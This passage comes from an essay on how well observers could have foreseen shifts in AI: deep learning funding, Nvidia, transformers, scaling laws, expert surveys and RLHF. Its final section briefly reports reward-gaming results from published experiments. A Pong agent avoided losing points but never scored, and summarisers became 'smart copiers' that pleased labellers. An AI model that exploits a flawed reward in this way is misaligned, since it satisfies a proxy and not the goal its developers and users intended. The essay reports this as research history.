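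The programme was called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) quotes the proposal's objectives, which were to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use those insights to build machines that learn in similar ways. Early members included Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng. Much of the programme's activity consisted of meetings. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students. By 2007, Hinton and Bengio were teaching deep networks there, alongside lectures on biological vision and on what happens when a person's two eyes see different images (CIFAR, *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School*, 2007). Hinton's list of workshops includes "Using GPUs for Machine Learning", held in Toronto in May 2011, more than a year before his students won the ImageNet contest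 using two gaming graphics cards.

The proposal correctly forecast the direction of progress but was mostly wrong about what would drive it. AlexNet depended far more on graphics cards and labelled photographs than on new discoveries about the brain. But the funded researchers were free to change their minds, and by 2011 they were meeting to discuss graphics cards.

CIFAR's support was a poor signal, though. It first made Hinton a fellow in 1987, as part of its earliest programme, and the fellowship ran until 1998. Anyone who concluded from this that neural networks were about to succeed would have waited 25 years. CIFAR also published the story of its early faith in Hinton on the day he won a Nobel Prize, and institutes don't publish similar articles about programmes that failed.

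The second early funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* reported in April 2009, with some mockery, that the agency planned a "Deep Learning" programme to search through drone video, starting with horses and cows. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA’s Role in Machine Learning*, also give 2009 as the start, while DARPA's own account, *Deep Learning*, gives 2010. Probably the call for proposals went out in 2009 and the funded work began the year after. Either way, the programme was public before most of the results on digits and traffic signs.

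DARPA wanted the software to learn from a large body of unlabelled data and to need far fewer labelled examples than existing methods. This made sense for the agency. It had more surveillance video than its analysts could watch, and nobody was going to label it all. It also matched the science of the time. Alspector and Dietterich write that the best example of deep learning in 2009 was the deep belief network, which learned mostly without labels. The field then went the other way. AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, because Li's group had found a cheap way to get labels for ordinary objects. DARPA had assumed that labels would stay scarce. (Learning without human labels did become central some years later, in language models, so the agency's preference looks better over a longer period.)

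It is unclear how much credit DARPA deserves. The agency describes many of the programme's techniques as the foundation of the later rise of AI, and Alspector and Dietterich thank it for its support. The universities DARPA lists as participants include Stanford, New York University and Montreal, but not Toronto, where AlexNet was built. DARPA, like CIFAR, had also funded neural networks before. It started a programme in 1988, amid excitement about backpropagation, and ran it for eight years. Then support vector machines took over and the funding fell.

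It is still surprising that these two funders moved before the vision conferences did. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) reviews earlier research on grant panels and concludes that funders usually accept a new paradigm later than conferences do, because panels mark down novel proposals. CIFAR and DARPA may have avoided this because they could rely less on a panel's average opinion. In Alspector and Dietterich's article, the computer scientist Daphne Koller recalls persuading a single DARPA programme manager to pay for an approach quite unlike the rest of the programme. Hinton's ordinary research grant from Canada's science and engineering council was much smaller, at $122,000 a year from 2007.

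### Nvidia's shares and Google's purchase

Investors had a direct reason to think about the future of graphics chips, and for years they had a low opinion of Nvidia's attempt to sell them to scientists. Understanding AI quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote that Wall Street "reacted with dismay" to the release of CUDA in late 2006. Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value by the end of 2008, though part of that fall came from the financial crisis rather than from investors' dislike of CUDA.

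The number of people downloading CUDA is a cleaner measure of interest, and it was just as discouraging. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, while deep networks trained on graphics cards set records in recognizing speech, digits and traffic signs. Anyone who used downloads to judge how close deep learning was would have become less confident as the evidence improved.

The people who mattered were too few to show up in either number. In 2009 Hinton had told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. If all of them had bought one for about $500, they would have spent half a million dollars, when Nvidia was spending billions on the new chip design. Nvidia's own staff seem not to have noticed either. Hinton told Witt that he wrote to the company about his talk and asked for a free card, and that "they said no".

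Witt told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia had built the technology "without any users, without any customers", and that its share price fell or stood still for ten years. In his view, markets do not work for technologies that take so long to pay off, but that may be too general a conclusion to draw from one company. Investors in 2008 were right that scientific computing was a small market, and neither they nor Huang knew that neural networks would become the main market. Investors valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion in 2012 and more than $3 trillion by late 2024.

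Companies close to the research also waited for the result. Google gave Hinton $40,000 in 2008 and $22,250 in each of 2011 and 2012. Microsoft gave him $10,000 in 2007 and $20,000 in each of 2010 and 2011, which he records as "unsolicited" gifts. In November 2012, the month after the presentation in Florence, Hinton and two students founded a company called DNNresearch. They sold its intellectual property to Google in March 2013. Understanding AI puts the price at $44 million, roughly 500 times the total of Google's earlier gifts.

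Google already knew about deep learning before that, since its own researchers had trained the network that recognised cats in June 2012, but now it would pay more for three people who knew how to do it. The purchase shows that a price can be a late signal. An outsider would have learned a great deal from a purchase of that size in 2010, but this one came only after the result was public and anyone could see why it mattered.

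### Researchers who changed course and researchers who didn't

Bao and colleagues studied how machine learning researchers responded once the shift had begun. They tracked all 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML between 2003 and 2012, following their papers at those conferences until 2022. The typical researcher in the group had been publishing for more than a decade when the shift began.

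For each researcher and year, they compared the titles and abstracts of that year's papers with the researcher's earlier ones. They used a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The resulting score, which they call persistence, runs from 0 to 100 and averaged 41. A researcher who started to use deep learning on an old problem would get a lower score, because the method had changed even though the problem had not. Bao and colleagues then related persistence to two outcomes: the number of papers, and their impact, meaning their citation rank (again from 0 to 100) among papers from the same conference and year. In simplified form, their model for impact is

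$$\text{impact}_{it} = \beta_1 P_{it} + \beta_2 P_{it}D_t + \text{controls} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the persistence of researcher $i$ in year $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 before the shift and 1 from 2013. $\alpha_i$ accounts for anything constant about a person, such as talent, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for anything that affected everyone in a given year. The controls cover the researcher's recent record and co-authors. The model therefore compares each person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones.

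Before 2013, persistence made no measurable difference to impact. Afterwards, a paper ten points closer to its author's earlier work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations ($\beta_2$ = −0.177). But a ten-point increase in persistence was also associated with about 0.28 more papers a year. Researchers who moved away from their old work may have published less because they needed time to learn the new methods.

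Researchers who had been doing well moved least. Each additional paper a researcher had published in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence. Larger teams and teams with a longer history together also changed less. Earlier citations had only a weak effect in the same direction. Bao and colleagues point out that this need not have been irrational, since productive researchers had the most output to lose. The pattern also means that a field's most prolific members may be poor guides to whether the field is about to change, even if they are honest, because their own work gives them little reason to look elsewhere.

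There is a citation penalty, but it is modest and its size depends on the method. Part of it exists because old topics went out of fashion. When Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic, the penalty shrank by about a fifth or somewhat more. In another test, they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. Afterwards, the persistent researcher in each pair published on average 0.84 more papers a year, and the difference in impact was only about one percentile point, too small to distinguish from chance. They do not claim to have shown that persistence caused the lower citations. The researchers who moved may have been those with the most transferable skills.

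Dropout is also a problem for the study. The number of yearly records fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, partly because nobody new could join the group after 2012. Those who left tended to be junior, with few papers and citations. Persistence before the shift did not predict who left, and the penalty became slightly larger when Bao and colleagues added the leavers back under a neutral assumption about how they would have fared.

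Most of these researchers were reacting to AlexNet, so their moves are no evidence that they had foreseen it. Their work before 2013 is a better test of foresight. Researchers whose earlier papers were closer to deep learning than the middle of the range published about 0.16 more papers a year after the shift than otherwise similar researchers whose papers were further from it. This difference is small, and either judgement or luck could explain why they were already working closer to deep learning.

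The citation penalty for researchers who did not move to deep learning was also slow to appear. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, reaching −0.276 by 2022. A researcher could have ignored the speech results of 2009, the traffic-sign results of 2011 and AlexNet, and still seen little effect on their citations until about three years after AlexNet.

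## Transformers and large-scale pretraining

While computer vision was settling on convolutional networks, most researchers working on language used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. After each word the network updates a list of numbers, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new word and $h_{t-1}$ is a summary of everything before it. The network can't start on the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so it makes poor use of a graphics chip's parallel processors. Information about the first word also has to survive 49 updates to reach the fiftieth.

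Researchers already had a partial remedy called attention, which lets a network use particular words directly instead of relying on the summary alone. They nearly always added it to a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that used attention without recurrence.

### How attention works

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, using weights that it learns in training. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to decide how relevant each of them is, then mixes their values in proportion. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

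$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query. In "The cat slept because it was tired", suppose the query for "it" gets scores of 3 with "cat", 1 with "slept" and 0 with "because" (the numbers are invented, and the example ignores the other words). The softmax function turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Here $e^3$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives 84%, 11% and 4%. The new representation of "it" therefore consists mostly of information about the cat.

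Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the numbers in the queries and keys were random with a variance of 1, the raw scores would have a variance of $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k = 64$, so a typical score would be around 8 or -8, and softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token. They suspected that this would leave the training algorithm with almost no gradient.

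The product $QK^{T}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and a chip can compute all the scores at once. During training, the model can therefore predict every token of a text in parallel, while a mask keeps each prediction from using the token being predicted or any later ones. The finished model still has to write one token at a time. Attention also connects any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are in the text. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

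The number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of $n$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, a layer of attention takes about $n^2d$ operations and a recurrent layer about $nd^2$. When $d = 512$, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 tokens and about ten times as many for 5,000.

### A better translation system

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer mainly on translation. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. An ensemble averages the output of several networks.

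| System | German score | French score | Operations to train (German) | Operations to train (French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| The same, as an ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
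| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

In English-to-German translation, the large transformer beat the best ensemble by two points with less than a third of the computation. In English-to-French, it won by half a point with about a fiftieth of the computation. (One sentence in the paper gives the French score as 41.0, which would put it behind both ensembles.) On eight graphics chips, the small model trained in 12 hours and the large one in three and a half days. The computation figures are estimates based on training time and chip speed, but the gaps are wide enough that the imprecision hardly matters.

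"Attention Is All You Need" was right about the direction of the field but didn't try to forecast the consequences. It said the researchers were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and planned to try them on images, audio and video, handle very long inputs, and make generating output less sequential. It gave some evidence that the design was general, because the transformer did well at analysing the grammar of sentences with little adjustment. It also reported that bigger models did better, based on models with between 28 million and 213 million weights. The plans did not include training on unlabelled text or making the model a thousand times larger, the two changes that made the transformer important.

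Other researchers took a while to switch. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017) reported tests of leading models in four fields, and its language and translation models were all recurrent. The experiments used about 50 years of chip time, though, so the researchers had probably chosen the models before the transformer appeared. Citation counts by Gururaja and colleagues suggest that most language researchers came to the transformer through a later model, BERT. In 2021, 27% of papers in the field's archive cited the transformer paper and 46.7% cited BERT. Only one other paper had ever been cited by more than 20% of a year's papers.

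### Pretraining, from GPT-1 to GPT-3

The second half of the shift was a change in training data. A translation system needs sentence pairs, and Vaswani and colleagues had 4.5 million for German and 36 million for French. Pretraining needs only text, because the model learns by predicting each next token and the text itself supplies the right answer. Developers can then fine-tune the model for a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. Learning from unlabelled data first had been central to the deep belief networks of 2006, but AlexNet had made it look unnecessary.

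OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. It learned to predict the next token and then needed fine-tuning for each task. Google followed in October with BERT, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. That made BERT good at classifying text and answering questions about it, but poorly suited to generating text. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed compared the rush of BERT papers with the years after AlexNet, when every other vision paper seemed to fine-tune an ImageNet network on a new data set.

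GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, using readers' votes as a free but rough check on quality.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion weights, 117 times as many. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists arithmetic, translation into English, anagrams and analogies from a college entrance test among these tasks. It puts the training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly 14,000 times as much as for the large translation model of 2017. That much compute was unusual for a language model but not for AI as a whole. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had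 used about half as much by 2017, so a laboratory willing to pay could have trained a very large language model earlier.

In 2020, Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that the initial consensus was that the paper was disappointing, because such a huge model had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Within half a year, by this account, the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were explaining that they had expected the result. The later account needs some caution, because Gwern was an enthusiast with a point to make about other people's hindsight. But the earlier one dates from the year GPT-3 appeared, and Gwern admits to having been surprised too, having expected the gains to shrink at around 100 billion weights.

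### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as the model or its training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a basic form with a floor and a power-law decline:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on new data, and $C$ is the amount of compute or data, or the number of weights. $L_\infty$ is a floor that scaling cannot remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor is a straight line with steepness $\alpha$. The same text treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments, which may not hold outside the tested range.

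Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu were among the first to measure these lines across several fields. They trained models on portions of a data set that roughly doubled in size each time, and looked for the best model at each size. The error fell along a power law in every field, but much more slowly than existing theory predicted (exponents of −0.5 or −1). The third column below follows from the measured exponents and is only a rough comparison, because the fields measure error in different ways.

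| Task | Measured exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |

They also found, as their other main result, that a better network design moved the line down without making it steeper. This suggested that a clever design gives a one-off gain, while more data keeps helping. A reader in 2017 could have concluded that scale was the safer investment, but probably not that language was the place to try it, because language had the flattest line of the four. The table doesn't show that text for next-word prediction needs no labels and that the internet is full of it.

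*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) took the next step by predicting the error from model size and data set size together. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published their now-famous measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that prediction error followed smooth power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends covering a range of more than ten million to one. The network's proportions hardly mattered, since a model could be 40 times wider relative to its depth and perform only a few per cent worse. Recurrent networks predicted the early part of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind later on.

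For a model with $N$ weights and plenty of data, the law is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the number of weights reduces the loss by about 5%, since $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$. Increasing the number of weights 117-fold, from the size of GPT-2 to the size of GPT-3, multiplies the loss by $117^{-0.076} \approx 0.70$, which lowers it from about 2.30 to 1.60. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.30 therefore means a typical probability of $e^{-2.30}$, or 10%, and a loss of 1.60 means 20%.

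That formula assumes unlimited data and very long training. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a law for compute, which suits real training runs better and has an exponent of 0.050. For GPT-3's training compute, it gives a loss of 1.76, or a typical probability of 17%. Under this law, halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off somewhere, because no model can predict text perfectly. They also found that their own laws conflict at around a trillion weights (give or take a factor of ten), where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model five times larger and use only twice the data, but this advice did not last. By 2022, as Gwern noted, DeepMind's newer Chinchilla laws implied that the largest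 models had been trained on too little data for their size.

### People who bet on scale in writing

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay published in March 2019, a month after GPT-2. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while. Then a simpler method that could use far more computation did better. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation, which researchers tend to forget because it changes little during a single project.

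Sutton was right about the general direction, and a reader who took the essay seriously would have paid attention to GPT-2. But the essay gives no date, does not mention transformers or pretraining, and recommends two families of methods, search and learning, that cover a great deal of AI. Falling prices also only partly explain GPT-3. Prices fell far less than 14,000-fold between 2017 and 2020, and most of the increase came from one company's decision to spend more on a language model than anyone had before. The roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged Sutton's view in a reply published within a week (Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*).

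OpenAI made the largest bet on scale. One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote the AlexNet paper, which predicted that faster chips and bigger data sets would improve results, and the company spent heavily on that assumption. Its scaling paper predicted that larger language models would perform better, and ended by suggesting that "big models may be more important than big data". Gwern estimates that OpenAI then spent about $5 million training GPT-3. That was a lot for a machine learning experiment but very little for a large company.

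Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3. The deal was good evidence that a serious company expected large-scale AI to be profitable, but outsiders could infer little from it about which kind. OpenAI was then at least as well known for a program that played a video game and for a robot hand as for its language models. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want OpenAI as a cloud computing customer.

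Gwern's forecast came after GPT-3, so it is not evidence of having foreseen that model. Gwern expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger to be worth building, at a time when many researchers thought the idea absurd. In the same essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". That forecast failed quickly. By 2022, Gwern was reporting that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling.

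### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran in May and June 2016, a year before the transformer paper. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. Each respondent answered questions about a random selection from 32 milestones, so only about 40 people considered any one milestone.

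One milestone was for AI to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass a plagiarism detector. The median answer was 9.6 years, or 2026. Another milestone was to translate most kinds of text between popular languages about as well as someone who speaks both but has no training as a translator. The median answer was 8 years, or 2024.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in 2023, Alexander counted the essay milestone as achieved that year and the translation milestone as not yet achieved. The essay forecast was therefore about three years too late. Alexander calls it exactly right because he gives the forecast as 2023. The dates probably differ because the researchers answered two versions of each question, and the published figure combines them. The best chatbots of 2024 could probably translate as well as the question required, which would make the translation forecast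 about right.

Across the whole list, Alexander found six milestones that came earlier than the forecasts and six that came later or were overdue. That is a good result for people who had no reason to practise forecasting, but he suspects luck played a part. Researchers seem to have given easy-sounding tasks a few years, harder ones five to ten, and the hardest about fifty, regardless of when they were asked. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, a mostly new group gave similar intervals, even for some tasks AI could already do.

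The 2016 answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When asked about automating every occupation, which amounts to nearly the same thing, they put the 50% mark at 122 years. Some individual forecasts were also badly wrong. The median for AI that could routinely prove publishable mathematical theorems was 43 years, which was far too long.

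The survey had questions about dates, a possible explosion of progress, safety, and how much inputs such as hardware speed up research. It had none about which approach would succeed, so readers could have learned nothing about a coming change of method even from perfect answers. A researcher who expected a recurrent network with a hand-built planner to write essays could give the same date as one who expected a giant model trained on web pages to do it.

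Another, less obvious problem with the format was that listing 32 milestones separately made it natural to imagine a separate system and research programme for each. Pretraining produced single models that could do many of the tasks, and the judges in Alexander's article decided that ChatGPT alone had reached five of the milestones. A survey could have revealed this assumption by asking how many milestones the same system would reach, but only someone who already suspected that one system could reach several would have thought to ask.

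### What language researchers thought of scale in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked about methods in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers can handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT. They reported answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who qualified. For most questions, they also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree.

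The boldest statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve "practically any important problem" in the field. Only 17% agreed. The average guess was 47%, the largest gap between belief and guess in the survey. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues objected to the focus on scale or wanted more ideas from other disciplines, but they guessed almost exactly how the field would split on whether a language model could understand language:

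| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on making models bigger | 72% | 58% |
| The field should use more insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Some generative model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

Half of the respondents also thought that some important problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science. The second result surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to draw clearly on either field.

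The sample leaned towards academics (73%), people in the United States (58%) and Twitter users. Academics had reason to dislike an approach that only rich companies could afford, and respondents who thought scale got too much attention were also more likely to think that companies had too much influence. Even so, such a bias would have to be enormous to reduce majority support for scale to 17%.

It would be unfair to call the other 83% simply wrong, because the statement was extreme. It covered every important problem and allowed no new techniques, and later progress did depend on new techniques, including better use of human feedback and training for long reasoning. A person could reject the statement and still expect large gains from scale, and 57% did agree that recent large-scale models were a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The 72% who thought scale got too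 much attention are harder to defend as forecasters, though some of them may have been judging what was good for the field rather than making a prediction.

Researchers' guesses about their peers' views are useful to anyone trying to judge what a field believes from its public discussion. In 2022 a newcomer would have heard so much about scaling that belief in it seemed to be the majority view, and researchers themselves made that mistake. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public conversation did not represent the field. If so, a forecaster who relied on conference talks and tweets would have predicted the future better than one who relied on survey answers, but would have misjudged what experts believed.

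The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues, which began that November, help explain the low opinion of scale. Many of the 26 researchers thought that adding resources reliably improved results. One said scaling was "super simple" once you had the hardware. This group saw it as low-status work that exploited an obvious trend. A minority disagreed, saying that training a large model takes difficult engineering and that recent models had shown new abilities where earlier attempts at scaling had brought diminishing returns.

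Both groups spoke after GPT-3, and some members after ChatGPT, so "obvious" may partly be hindsight. But the first group's attitude shows that a researcher can accept a trend and still fail to act on it. Conferences reward surprising ideas rather than results that anyone could get by spending more money, so the researchers who thought scaling was predictable had little professional reason to work on it.

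### How much the curve predicted

This was arguably the most predictable of the four shifts. Observers before AlexNet had a handful of records and some general arguments about hardware, whereas observers before GPT-3 had a formula. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., January 2020) let anyone choose a compute budget and calculate how much better a much larger model would be at predicting text. GPT-3 appeared four months later and, as Gwern noted with some amazement, stayed on the trend at more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the original experiments.

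But hardly anyone cares about the loss for its own sake. In the calculation above, a typical token's probability would rise from about 10% to something under 20%. Those numbers don't indicate that the larger model would add, unscramble anagrams or learn a new task from three examples. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing the inventions behind it, and wrote that steady improvement might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

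Benchmarks were only partly useful for predicting what larger models could do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online analysis of how GPT-3's successors might do, had to project each benchmark separately from the results of eight models of different sizes, because the scaling laws do not cover such tasks. This was possible only after GPT-3's results were out. Gwern thought the standard benchmarks missed much of what was new about GPT-3, since their scores would not lead anyone to expect it to write jokes or working computer code.

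People could therefore agree about the loss curve and still disagree about what larger models would be able to do. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* sets out the enthusiasts' argument, which begins with the claim that the loss will keep falling. It nevertheless predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but it was wrong. Models later became very good at abstract reasoning, partly because of the training methods of the next two shifts.

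I think the objection is correct but weaker than it sounds. A laboratory could decide that a larger model was worth $5 million without knowing which abilities would appear. It needed some confidence that the training run would not fail, and the curve provided that. GPT-2 had already shown that a model with a lower loss could do things its predecessor could not. Together these justified a high probability that GPT-3 would be clearly better and a modest one that it would be better in some important new way.

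The measurements that favored large transformers trained on text became public only four months before GPT-3, so forecasters outside OpenAI had little time to use them. The 2017 curves came two and a half years before GPT-3, but they described recurrent networks and suggested that language was the least promising area to scale. OpenAI had the later measurements before they were published, and Tom Brown, who led the GPT-3 paper, helped make them.

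## Assistants trained on human feedback

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but users had to find a prompt that got it to do them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories. It had learned to continue web pages, and a page with one writing exercise often has others, so this was a sensible continuation. RLHF trains such a model to give the kind of answer that people want.

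### How people's choices become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula that measures how helpful an answer is. People can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from their choices.

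Developers begin with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. From thousands of these choices, the developers train a second network, called the reward model, which gives any answer $A$ a score $r(A)$. The scores predict the probability that a person will prefer $A$ to $B$:

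$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared its model of human preferences to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates each player's chance of winning.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.4/10.1, or 73%. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person chooses A and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the person chooses B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

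The last step is to train the language model to write answers with high scores. The reward model is only a rough copy of people's judgement, and it can give a high score to strange text unlike anything people compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(A) = r(A) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\rho(A)}$$

$\pi(A)$ is the probability of answer A under the model being trained, $\rho(A)$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and a strange answer C scores 3 but has become 1,000 times as likely during training as it was in the original model. The penalty is $0.2 \times \ln 1000 \approx 1.4$, which reduces C's score to 1.6. Answer A is only twice as likely as before, so its penalty is 0.1 and its reduced score is 1.9. Training therefore favours A, even though C has the higher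 score before the penalty.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers had trained programs with human feedback well before 2017. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern method back to TAMER, a system in which people repeatedly scored a program's actions and the program learned to predict the scores. Christiano and colleagues cite 2009 work on TAMER and a 2011 experiment in which Richard Sutton and others trained a prosthesis controller. The tasks were simple, and the older methods needed far too much human attention to train a deep network that learns from thousands of hours of experience.

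Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and included Shane Legg, found a way to train programs with little human feedback. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program never got past the first level of one game, but it beat an ordinary algorithm in a driving game because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars it had to overtake. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

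In the same experiments, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The program then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Training the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style took only 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations. People then preferred the new model's text to the original's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the text and skipped the opening chatter. The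 paid labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the text. They may have been using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They picked the same Reddit summary as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and about 60% agreement among the researchers themselves.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of the problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by training the labellers more carefully and answering their questions in a shared chat room. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. A 1.3-billion-weight model trained on these comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer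 summaries, and correcting for length removed about a third of their advantage at the largest size tested. They also did well on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise.

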